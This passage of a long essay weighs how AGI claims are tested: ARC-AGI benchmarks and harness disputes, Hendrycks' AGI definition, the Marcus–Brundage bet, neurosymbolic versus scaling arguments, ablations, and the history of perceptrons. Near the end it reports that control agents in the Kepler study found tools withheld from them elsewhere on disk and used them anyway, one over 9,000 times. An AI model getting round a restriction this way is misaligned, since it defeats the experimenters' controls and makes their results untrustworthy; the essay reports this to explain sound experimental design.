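Chollet's own organisation does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, and Marcus agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found the first Astra's results impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In the month that the next version got its perfect score, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were already complaining about it.

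### Moved goalposts and corrected measures

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, both times around the time AI systems were mastering the old one. People impressed by the results may see this as unfairly changing the standard for success.

The dates mostly favour ARC Prize. On 6 December 2024, it announced that many of the original puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force search and carried little information about general intelligence. It also suspected that its sets of puzzles were not equally hard for people, and said that a second version was coming. o3 achieved its breakthrough score on the original only on 20 December, according to ARC Prize's timeline. ARC Prize was likewise already developing the third version when it wrote that the second "remains undefeated".

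A sceptic can always say in advance that a test is imperfect, so it also matters whether people can pass the new test. If the designers had made the puzzles harder for everyone, low AI scores would not reveal a gap between people and machines. But ARC Prize tries its games out on people, who can solve all of them.

A corrected test should also measure the same thing as the old one. ARC-AGI-2 did, but ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether a system can explore and choose goals, because its designers consider intelligence interactive. Sutton would approve, but this is partly a change in what the designers want to measure, so a low score on ARC-AGI-3 is no reason to dismiss a high score on ARC-AGI-2.

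ARC Prize took the earlier scores seriously. In its review of that year's competition, ARC Prize (2025) ranked the arrival of AI reasoning systems alongside the invention of LLMs, though it maintained that AGI would require new ideas. Chollet has said that the series will end, and that he will accept that AGI exists, when nobody can make a benchmark that is easy for people and impossible for AI. This commits him to a criterion but sets no deadline, and a determined designer could keep looking for such a benchmark for years.

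A dispute about the test conditions is harder to resolve. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* criticised the official harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games. OpenAI's alternative kept the model's reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

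Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, took the opposite view after Astra's success and added that ARC Prize had revised five metrics after the launch. The harness does matter. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 38.6% in the standard setup and 98.4% in the adapted one. But the title goes too far, because the adapted harness preserves the model's own reasoning, and people playing the games can remember their earlier thoughts too. The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. ARC Prize published both scores, so readers can choose the comparison they care about.

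The same standards apply to Sutton. His definition of intelligence is older than LLMs, so he did not invent it to exclude them. But he did not explain why mathematics was different until Patel mentioned the gold medals. His position would be stronger if he had named a result outside mathematics that would change his mind.

### Fixing the target

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to set a shared target by defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, and Yoshua Bengio, one of its pioneers, are both co-authors, so people with very different views of the current approach can agree on a definition.

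They based the test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory over decades by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and scored two of OpenAI's models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
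|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which includes recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation. This is close to Sutton's complaint that LLMs don't learn on the job. Progress on this weakness should impress both Sutton, who starts from reinforcement learning, and the testers, who start from the study of human abilities.

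The total is less informative than the separate scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the simple average because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that a system could score 90% while remembering nothing new, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. They accept that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%.

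Deciding what counts as memory is harder than choosing a weight for it. An LLM can seem to have a long-term memory because it can take in a long document or conversation at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to cover for a weakness, and doubt that it would work for tasks that depend on weeks of experience. Frieder's system keeps notes in files. A grader who only checks whether a system remembers yesterday's conversation might give full marks for good notes, while another might call them a contortion and give none. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the treatment of memory among the choices that the definition leaves open, along with the weights and how to adapt human tests to machines.

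Adapting the tests is risky because a short test of a person relies on abilities that usually go together in people. Someone who can summarise a film they saw last week can probably also remember a new colleague's name. A machine's abilities may not go together in the same way, so a grader may need to test many more of them separately. Hendrycks and colleagues break the ten abilities into narrower ones, which helps, but they admit that their examples don't cover everything.

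### Dropping the target

Some researchers think a better definition would not solve the problem. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the word gives people a false impression that they share a goal. They cite a reported agreement under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company's systems could meet that condition without satisfying Chollet or Sutton, or satisfy either of them without ever making that much money.

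Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that incentives and luck can determine which goals researchers adopt. Top benchmark scores bring attention and money even when they poorly predict how a system will perform in use. ARC was partly an attempt to encourage new ideas, but they think it has become another leaderboard to climb. Its competitions have produced openly available methods that other researchers can build on, a better outcome than these critics feared, though developers do compete for the top score.

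Their alternative is for researchers to state specific goals, pursue several at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. This would make many disputes easier to settle. Two teams that want software to detect a particular disease can agree on which errors matter and compare their systems on new patients. But the winner would show only that its method was better for that disease, so people would still disagree about which approach will lead to AGI.

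Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should define AGI better instead of abandoning it. They concede that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the problems they describe, but reply that the word now carries so much hype that even a careful definition would not protect people from misleading claims. Huang and Brockman's announcements, which came with no definition, suggest that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right about how people use the word. That is a good reason to ask anyone who claims to have achieved AGI which test they have in mind, but it doesn't show that researchers should give up the goal.

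### Betting on the outcome

People who disagree about a definition may still agree on a bet. In 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought people were exaggerating AI's prospects, bet against AI producing a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. The bet worked well because its claim was narrow and mathematicians already have a good idea of what such journals publish.

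Broader forecasts take more work to make testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the AI company Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but criticizes it as too vague. The post tries to define Anthropic's "powerful AI" precisely enough for events to prove the prediction right or wrong. It also calls for intermediate predictions, so that people can change their minds before the deadline.

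The best-known bet about AGI has ten parts. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same with a new novel
- write accurate, engaging biographies and obituaries
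- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from conversations with a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage offered odds of ten to one, staking $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Normally, someone would need to be about 91% sure of winning to offer such odds. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever won, so the result only determines who chooses the charities. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

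The bet is still open. Marcus, one of its parties, wrote on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. The Navier–Stokes result came just afterwards, and the judges might or might not count it as a Nobel-calibre discovery. Astra helped to turn that proof into a form that a computer could check, but one proof would not be enough to pass the proof task. After Litt raised concerns about that task, Marcus and Brundage softened it to cover only proofs that build on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, with a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20. Astra's success at the ARC games is relevant to the video-game task, although most video games are longer and more complicated.

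The judges will need their broad discretion to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book and how much developers may adapt a system to each task. Marcus and Brundage ruled out using ten completely separate systems but allowed some tailoring, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The Navier–Stokes proof is an awkward case because an internal model found it and Astra then checked it.

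If Brundage wins, Marcus will find it hard to deny that AI has become much more general, since both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of this. A loss for Brundage would show much less, because an AI that managed seven tasks would still be extraordinary. Most well-educated adults could not manage eight, so a system could count as AGI under the definition that Marcus later signed with Hendrycks and colleagues, and Brundage could still lose the bet.

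The bet also doesn't restrict which methods a winning system may use. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he called Astra's use of them "extraordinarily vindicating". He could therefore lose the bet to a system he regards as proof of his own ideas.

Sutton and Patel could test their disagreement more directly with a bet. They could have an LLM agent work for the same clients for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy that has the clients' files but none of the first agent's notes. They could make the same comparison between an experienced human employee and a new one. If experience helped the agent about as much as it helped the person, Sutton would have to give up the claim that systems built on LLMs can't learn on the job. He could still say that LLMs are the wrong starting point, and he told Patel that he is content to be out of step with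 his field for decades. He would therefore also need to agree on a date by which a system that started from experience alone should have done better.

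## What a success shows about the approach behind it

If an AI does eight of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, both men will have to accept that it succeeded, but they may still disagree about why. A modern AI system combines a trained network, large amounts of human text, ordinary software and a lot of computing power, so supporters of several approaches can each say that the part they favor caused the success.

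### The missing cookies

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that nobody can tell how a system solved a problem just from the fact that it solved it. Anyone who tries commits a fallacy called affirming the consequent:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
2. The system passed the test.
3. Therefore, the system has general intelligence.

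The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because something else may explain why the system passed. Roitblat says missing cookies don't show who took them, and a student who passes an exam may know the subject or only the answer key.

One of his examples is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a checkerboard with two opposite corners cut off. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners were the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods correctly give the answer no, so a tester who sees only the answer can't tell them apart. A much larger board would help, because trying every arrangement quickly becomes impractical as the board grows, while the colour argument takes no longer.

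People on both sides of the dispute about symbols have made this mistake. They commonly make it when they draw scientific conclusions about the nature of thought from deep learning's success. *My argument against AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, calling the success of machine translation "the last nail in the coffin of symbolic AI". The post points out that neural networks can also write correct programs in Python, a symbolic system with strict grammatical rules. A network's success at a language therefore doesn't show that the language has no such rules.

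Roitblat also describes how a model could pass Chollet's ARC puzzles without doing any reasoning. People would label the possible grids with the rules they illustrate, and the model would only report what the people had decided. This is an implausible explanation of any real score, since there are $10^{900}$ ways to colour a 30-by-30 grid with ten colours. But Roitblat needs only a possible alternative to show that passing the puzzles doesn't prove a model can reason. Someone deciding which approach to fund also needs to know how likely that alternative is.

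### How much a success should count

If one child was at school all day and another was home alone, the missing cookies do tell you something. They don't prove that the child at home took them, but they make it more likely. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, says how much more. For two rival theories $A$ and $B$ and a success $S$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid B)}.$$

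The left side is the odds on $A$ against $B$ after the success. The first fraction on the right is the odds before it, and the last is how likely the success was if $A$ is true, divided by how likely it was if $B$ is true. A success therefore favours an approach only to the degree that it was more likely under that approach than under its rival.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are the only candidates and someone initially considers them equally probable. If the success was 90% likely under $A$ and 60% likely under $B$, the odds on $A$ rise by a factor of 1.5, and its probability goes from 50% to 60%. If the success was only 10% likely under $B$, the odds rise by a factor of 9, and the probability of $A$ goes to 90%.

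| Chance of success if $A$ is true | Chance of success if $B$ is true | Probability of $A$ after a success | Probability of $A$ after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |

When both sides expected the success, supporters of $A$ gained only 10 points from it, but they would have lost 30 after a failure.

People who gave $A$ different probabilities before the success can still disagree afterwards. A sceptic who gave $A$ only a 10% chance would raise it to 14% if both sides had expected the success, and to 50% if only $A$'s supporters had. The rule also can't account for theories that nobody has thought of. If a third theory $C$ made the success as likely as $A$ did, the success is no reason to prefer $A$ to $C$, so part of Roitblat's objection still holds.

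The same reasoning applies to failures. Marcus wrote that GPT-2's mistakes were evidence against the idea that a system could learn to think from data alone. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Scott Alexander replied that supporters of scaling also expected GPT-2 to make mistakes, because it was tiny. GPT-3 was about a hundred times bigger and did noticeably better, though Marcus could still find questions it got wrong. If both theories predicted that a small network would reason badly, its bad reasoning was only weak evidence for one theory over the other.

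The hard part in practice is finding out what each side expected, because either side can easily claim afterwards that its theory predicted the result. Alexander at least wrote down probabilities, giving a 90% chance that the first AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66% chance that it would do so without a major shift towards the deliberately added neurosymbolic systems that Marcus favours. But he didn't say whether giving a language model a Python interpreter would count as such a shift, and that became the main point in dispute.

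### Who gets the credit for o3 and Claude Code

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus argued that the leading companies had adopted his ideas without admitting it. OpenAI's o3 could write a Python program, run it, and use the result in its answer. A Python interpreter follows explicit rules, so Marcus counted the combination as neurosymbolic, and he quoted Chollet saying the same. He found that o3 could build a small crossword grid by running code, while a version of ChatGPT that apparently didn't run code put non-words in the grid.

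His favourite evidence was a chart from the launch of Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Without tools, extra computing power brought smaller and smaller gains. Adding tools raised the score from about 25% to about 39%, by xAI's figures. But those tools included web search, and looking up a fact is different from reasoning with symbols.

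Critics replied that none of this was new. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one commenter wrote that if a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, AI companies "have been 'winning' since 2022". Others saw no conflict with scaling. Benjamin Todd, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, had pointed out in February 2025 that reasoning models are still LLMs with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. The engineer Marc Brooker (2025) argued that Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" warns against building in how people think they think, and that running code does not do this. Some ways of computing are more efficient than others, and a short program is a better way to add up a column of figures than billions of multiplications inside a network.

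Almost everyone who believes in scaling would expect a language model to do better at arithmetic with a calculator. If they gave that a probability of 0.9 and Marcus gave it 0.95, the result should raise an undecided person's confidence in Marcus's view from 50% to about 51%. The result is stronger evidence against the view of Hinton, who told an audience in 2018 that combining neural networks with symbolic systems was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Marcus is right that anyone who took that advice would have missed a useful tool.

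Marcus made a stronger claim in April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, which lets a language model read and edit files and run commands. Anthropic had accidentally published the program's source code at the end of March, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argued that the code had classical symbolic AI at its centre, in a block of 3,167 lines called print.ts with 486 branch points. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he concluded. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

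Marcus is right that Claude Code is more than a language model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that the product's own documentation describes it as a harness with a model inside. But the number of branch points is weak evidence of symbolic reasoning, since a payroll program can have hundreds of them too. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) gives the same figure as a measure of how tangled the code is. Marcus may also have picked the wrong file, because *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) finds the loop that runs the agent in a different file, query.ts. That mistake would matter little, since query.ts is also conventional code.

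The word "because" is a bigger problem, since the leak revealed what Claude Code contains but not how well it would work with simpler rules or a weaker model. In a follow-up post, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus wrote that "version 4.6" had particularly impressed him. The leaked program was version 2.1.88, and 4.6 is the version number of the Claude model people were running inside it. The improvement he noticed may well have come from a better neural network.

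### Whether Marcus has weakened his claim

Some critics called the 2025 essay a surrender. As they remember it, Marcus spent years calling language models the wrong approach, and now he counts a language model with a Python interpreter as a victory.

His earlier writing doesn't support the simplest version of this charge. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI, but that researchers didn't need to abandon it. In his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that scaling alone would not be enough and again recommended hybrids. An article in Noema took him to mean that deep learning was "incapable of further progress", which goes well beyond his argument for hybrids.

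However, he used to say much more about what networks couldn't do. In the 2018 paper, he recalled training small networks in the 1990s to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers for training. The networks learned to repeat even numbers, including some they hadn't seen, but failed on every odd number, answering 14 when given 15, for example. Marcus thought that networks in 2018 still had this weakness and would do badly on anything too far from their training data. He also wrote that common-sense problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for". GPT-4's results on HellaSwag later made that claim hard to defend.

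Marcus also had in mind a system in which neural networks would handle perception and symbolic systems would handle inference and abstraction. In o3 and Claude Code, the network does much of the abstract work. It reads the problem, selects programming as a way to solve it and writes the program, which the interpreter then runs. Marcus partly acknowledges this in his 2025 essay, where he writes that AGI will need far more integration than a "mere bolt-on" and that it may be a mistake to leave language models at the core.

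He has recommended hybrids all along, but the systems he now points to are not the kind he described. They are evidence for his view that symbolic tools are useful, but only weak evidence for his view that neural networks need something else to do their reasoning.

An approach is easier to vindicate when it is defined broadly. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church", and Marcus's list of its successes ranges from the protein-folding program AlphaFold to Claude Code. If he counts every successful combination of neural and symbolic methods, he should also count the failures. Scientific American describes one from a 2023 paper by Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question about someone touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's formal language. The translation looked right at first, but it contained errors,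 including a statement that the date was touching the object.

### Hand-made parts and learned parts

Sutton's objection to hand-crafted symbolic parts doesn't apply to all symbolic parts. He treats symbolic parts and hand-made parts as if they went together, and they often do, as in Cyc. But when a language model writes a Python program, the program is symbolic and no person made it. Marcus can count that as a success for symbols without Sutton having to count it as a failure of learning.

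The rules in a harness are a better test of Sutton's view, because engineers can choose how much to build in. If he is right, elaborate harnesses should help today's models but help each new generation less.

LeCun has raised a deeper objection, that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One difficulty is that gradient descent needs an error that changes gradually. A rule that returns only true or false doesn't provide one, because its output stays the same until it flips. Some researchers get around this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be 0.7 true. Others leave the rules alone and use reinforcement learning, which needs only a signal of whether the final result was right. Google DeepMind did that with AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems, so neural networks and symbolic rules can work together at least where a computer can check the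 answer.

### Two years of the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof's best-known result came in 2024, when it competed alongside AlphaGeometry 2 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof's network proposed steps in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check step by step, and learned from the proofs that passed. AlphaGeometry 2, like its predecessor, paired a network with a symbolic engine. Days later, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) took the result as support for his view.

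A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal standard with a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Google's Gemini Deep Think; an experimental OpenAI model |
| Language of the proofs | Formal | Ordinary |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 each |
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 each |
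| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 |
| Time | Up to three days for one problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Human translation of the problems | Yes | No |

The comparison controls for a few important things. The problems were new each year, so no system could have memorised the answers. A solution had to be a complete proof, and graders used the same seven-point scale. Google also built systems of both kinds, so the difference isn't just between a strong laboratory and a weak one.

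But the 2025 systems also benefited from another year's progress in language models, and the companies didn't publish how much computing power they used or exactly how they trained their models. The problems also differed between the two years. Although the systems' score rose from 28 to 35 points, they barely improved relative to the students. They scored one point below the gold-medal cutoff in 2024 and exactly at it in 2025.

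Comparing results from the same year removes some of these differences. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its system Aristotle solved five of the 2025 problems with proofs that Lean had checked, the same number as systems that worked in ordinary language.

The 2025 results count against the view that a language model needs a formal checker to win gold. They don't show that a checker is useless, since a computer could check Aristotle's proofs, while Google's and OpenAI's needed expert graders. Outsiders also can't tell whether formal proofs were part of the 2025 systems' training, because so much of it is secret.

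### Taking a system apart

Comparing whole systems rarely shows which part caused the success. In his follow-up post on Claude Code, Marcus reports a Tufts University study that tested robot systems on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, while the best purely neural system succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which the hybrid hadn't seen in training, it still succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. The hybrid also used far less energy. But the Tower of Hanoi is hard mainly because it requires planning, and Marcus concedes that the hybrid was purpose-built. The result is a good reason to give a robot a planner for this kind of puzzle, but a weaker reason to expect the same advantage on tasks in general.

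A more direct method is to remove one component and run the rest on the same tasks, which researchers call an ablation. AlphaGeometry's developers did this with the first version of their system, using 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with hand-written rules for adding points and lines | 18 |
| Symbolic engine with the trained network | 25 |

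The network solved seven more problems than the hand-written rules did, which fits Sutton's view, but the symbolic engine solved almost half the set without a network, which fits Marcus's. GPT-4 on its own solved none, though it was a different network and had no special training in geometry.

Even this clean result depended on which methods remained after the network was removed. Shiven Sinha and colleagues later combined the symbolic methods with an algebraic technique from the 1970s and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, without any neural network. This cut the network's lead over the best purely symbolic system from seven problems to four.

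A fair ablation also has to keep the computing power equal. Suppose a system's network writes 100 possible proofs and a checker picks one. Removing the checker and having the network write a single proof would also take away 99 attempts. The network should still get the same computing power, perhaps for a longer chain of reasoning about one proof.

Credit can also depend on which part changes first. Take an agent made of a model and a harness, with these invented success rates:

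| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% |
| New model | 60% | 65% |

Upgrading both raises the success rate by 45 points. If the developers change the model first, it seems to add 40 of those points and the harness five. If they change the harness first, it seems to add 30 and the model 15. Neither account is wrong, because the harness mostly makes up for weaknesses that the new model doesn't have. Someone would side with Marcus after running only the tests in the top row, and with Sutton after running only those in the bottom row.

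Real models and harnesses do interact, according to *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). It reviewed 325 experiments on coding agents to see what they reported about the model and the harness, and which comparisons isolated the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) made such a comparison, testing two models in three harnesses on the same 50 programming tasks. Changing the harness changed the success rate by at most eight percentage points, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The number of tokens used per solved task varied much more, by a factor of 40.

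That result counts against the claim that a coding agent's harness is what makes it good, but doesn't refute it. All three harnesses gave the model tools and ran it in a loop, so the experiment didn't test how much a harness adds compared with having none. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) kept the model's weights, the tasks and the size of its working memory fixed, and found that a harness which showed the model a shorter, changing view of its past work affected what the model accomplished.

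Researchers can't remove a coding agent's harness completely, since a model without one can't open a file. They can reduce it to a minimum, but capable agents make even that difficult. *Kepler* (2026), an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games, was compared with six control agents that had the same model and games but only basic tools for observing and acting. Its developers concluded that its elaborate harness gave roughly no net advantage. They then discovered that all six control agents had found the withheld tools elsewhere on the disk. Three had copied them, and the others had written short programs to run the originals. One agent had used them more than 9,000 times. The developers withdrew their conclusion and said that a valid control would have to block access to the tools and test that the block worked.

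## How past contests were closed and reopened

Researchers can only examine how a system works if someone has paid to build it. For long periods, hardly anyone would pay for neural networks because most researchers thought the approach had failed. They came to that view in the late 1960s, dropped it in the 1980s, returned to it in the 1990s and dropped it again after 2012. The core idea, a network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections, hardly changed throughout.

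### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In July 1958, the US Office of Naval Research invited reporters to Washington to hear about the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also reported Rosenblatt's prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was only one difficult step beyond that.

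Nobody had built the perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on a large IBM computer. He showed it squares on the left or the right of a field. It learned to tell the two positions apart after 30 or 40 examples, and was right in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that this task required little. The perceptron judged similarity by how much two images overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared on either side at random.

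A perceptron makes decisions by adding up evidence. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and answers 1 ("yes") if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i w_i x_i > \theta, \qquad y = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

When the perceptron wrongly answers 0, it raises the weights of the inputs that were on, and when it wrongly answers 1, it lowers them. Rosenblatt correctly claimed that this procedure would eventually find a set of weights that classified all the examples correctly, if one existed. His team then built a physical version, the Mark I. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes its 400 photoelectric cells and the electric motors that changed its weights.

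Olazaran disputes the claim, often made in short histories of the field, that Rosenblatt's exaggerations provoked a justified backlash. Rosenblatt openly discussed his machine's limitations, and he complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Symbolic AI got the same kind of coverage but kept its funding, so exaggeration can't be the whole reason why neural networks lost theirs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though Minsky denied saying it.

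### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had been at school with Rosenblatt and had built a neural network himself as a student. By the early 1960s the two were arguing on conference platforms, and Minsky began to ask what a perceptron could never do. He and his colleague Seymour Papert published their answers in *Perceptrons* (1969). They wrote that such machines usually did well on very simple problems but got worse very quickly as the problems got harder, and they wanted to know why.

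The best-known example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a perceptron with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ could compute it. Then its four answers would require:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{inputs } 0, 0 \text{ give } 0: &\quad 0 \le \theta \\
\text{inputs } 1, 0 \text{ give } 1: &\quad w_1 > \theta \\
\text{inputs } 0, 1 \text{ give } 1: &\quad w_2 > \theta \\
\text{inputs } 1, 1 \text{ give } 0: &\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
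\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. That contradicts the last line, so no such weights exist for training to find.

A second layer removes the problem. One hidden unit, $h_1$, returns 1 if $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$, and another, $h_2$, returns 1 if $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$. The output unit returns 1 if $h_1 - h_2 > 0.5$.

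| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ (at least one) | $h_2$ (both) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert were more interested in geometry, such as whether a drawing is all in one piece. They considered a perceptron whose inputs come from detectors that each cover only a small patch of the picture, and tested it on four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first figure is in separate pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both leaves it in pieces again. For the perceptron to get the first three figures right, each change on its own must raise the total past the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so when both change, the perceptron adds the two amounts and wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or proof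 again, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

Bigger detectors don't help much. Minsky and Papert calculated that a perceptron needs detectors that each cover many hundreds of points to recognise connectedness on a grid of 100 by 100 points. For some other tasks, the largest weight has to be so much bigger than the smallest that no simple device could store both. Minsky and Papert were also unimpressed by the guarantee that a perceptron would eventually learn whatever it could represent. A machine that tried every possible setting would also eventually find one that worked, so the important question was how long learning took.

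All of this concerned networks with one layer of adjustable weights. They had no theorem about deeper networks, but wrote that it was an important problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, because they said it was a hunch and invited others to refute it, though many of their readers treated it as a theorem.

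Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to *Perceptrons* in 1970 by pointing out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, or which of the two spirals on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception, so he had no reason to want a machine that could do either. This was a good answer for a psychologist but a weaker one for an engineer, since an ordinary computer program can do both with very little memory.

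Block also complained that the one-layer machine was only meant to be a "temporary handhold". He was right that the theorems did not apply beyond it. But neither he nor anyone else in the debate had a good way to train a deeper network, so in 1970 both sides were guessing about what deeper networks could do.

### Why researchers gave up

Most of the field had already moved to other work by the time the book appeared. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who led one of the main neural network groups, had applied his learning rule to antennas and telephone systems, where it worked well. He told Olazaran that the theorems were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had studied. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its neural network funding in 1966 and turned to symbolic robotics.

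Rosenblatt carried on, but without the money for large machines. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never persuaded ARPA to fund him, and according to Denicoff he was failing to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out. From the mid-1960s, the US government also wanted quicker practical returns from research. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Cardon and colleagues report that between 1964 and 1974 a small group of symbolic AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what ARPA and the US Air Force spent on AI.

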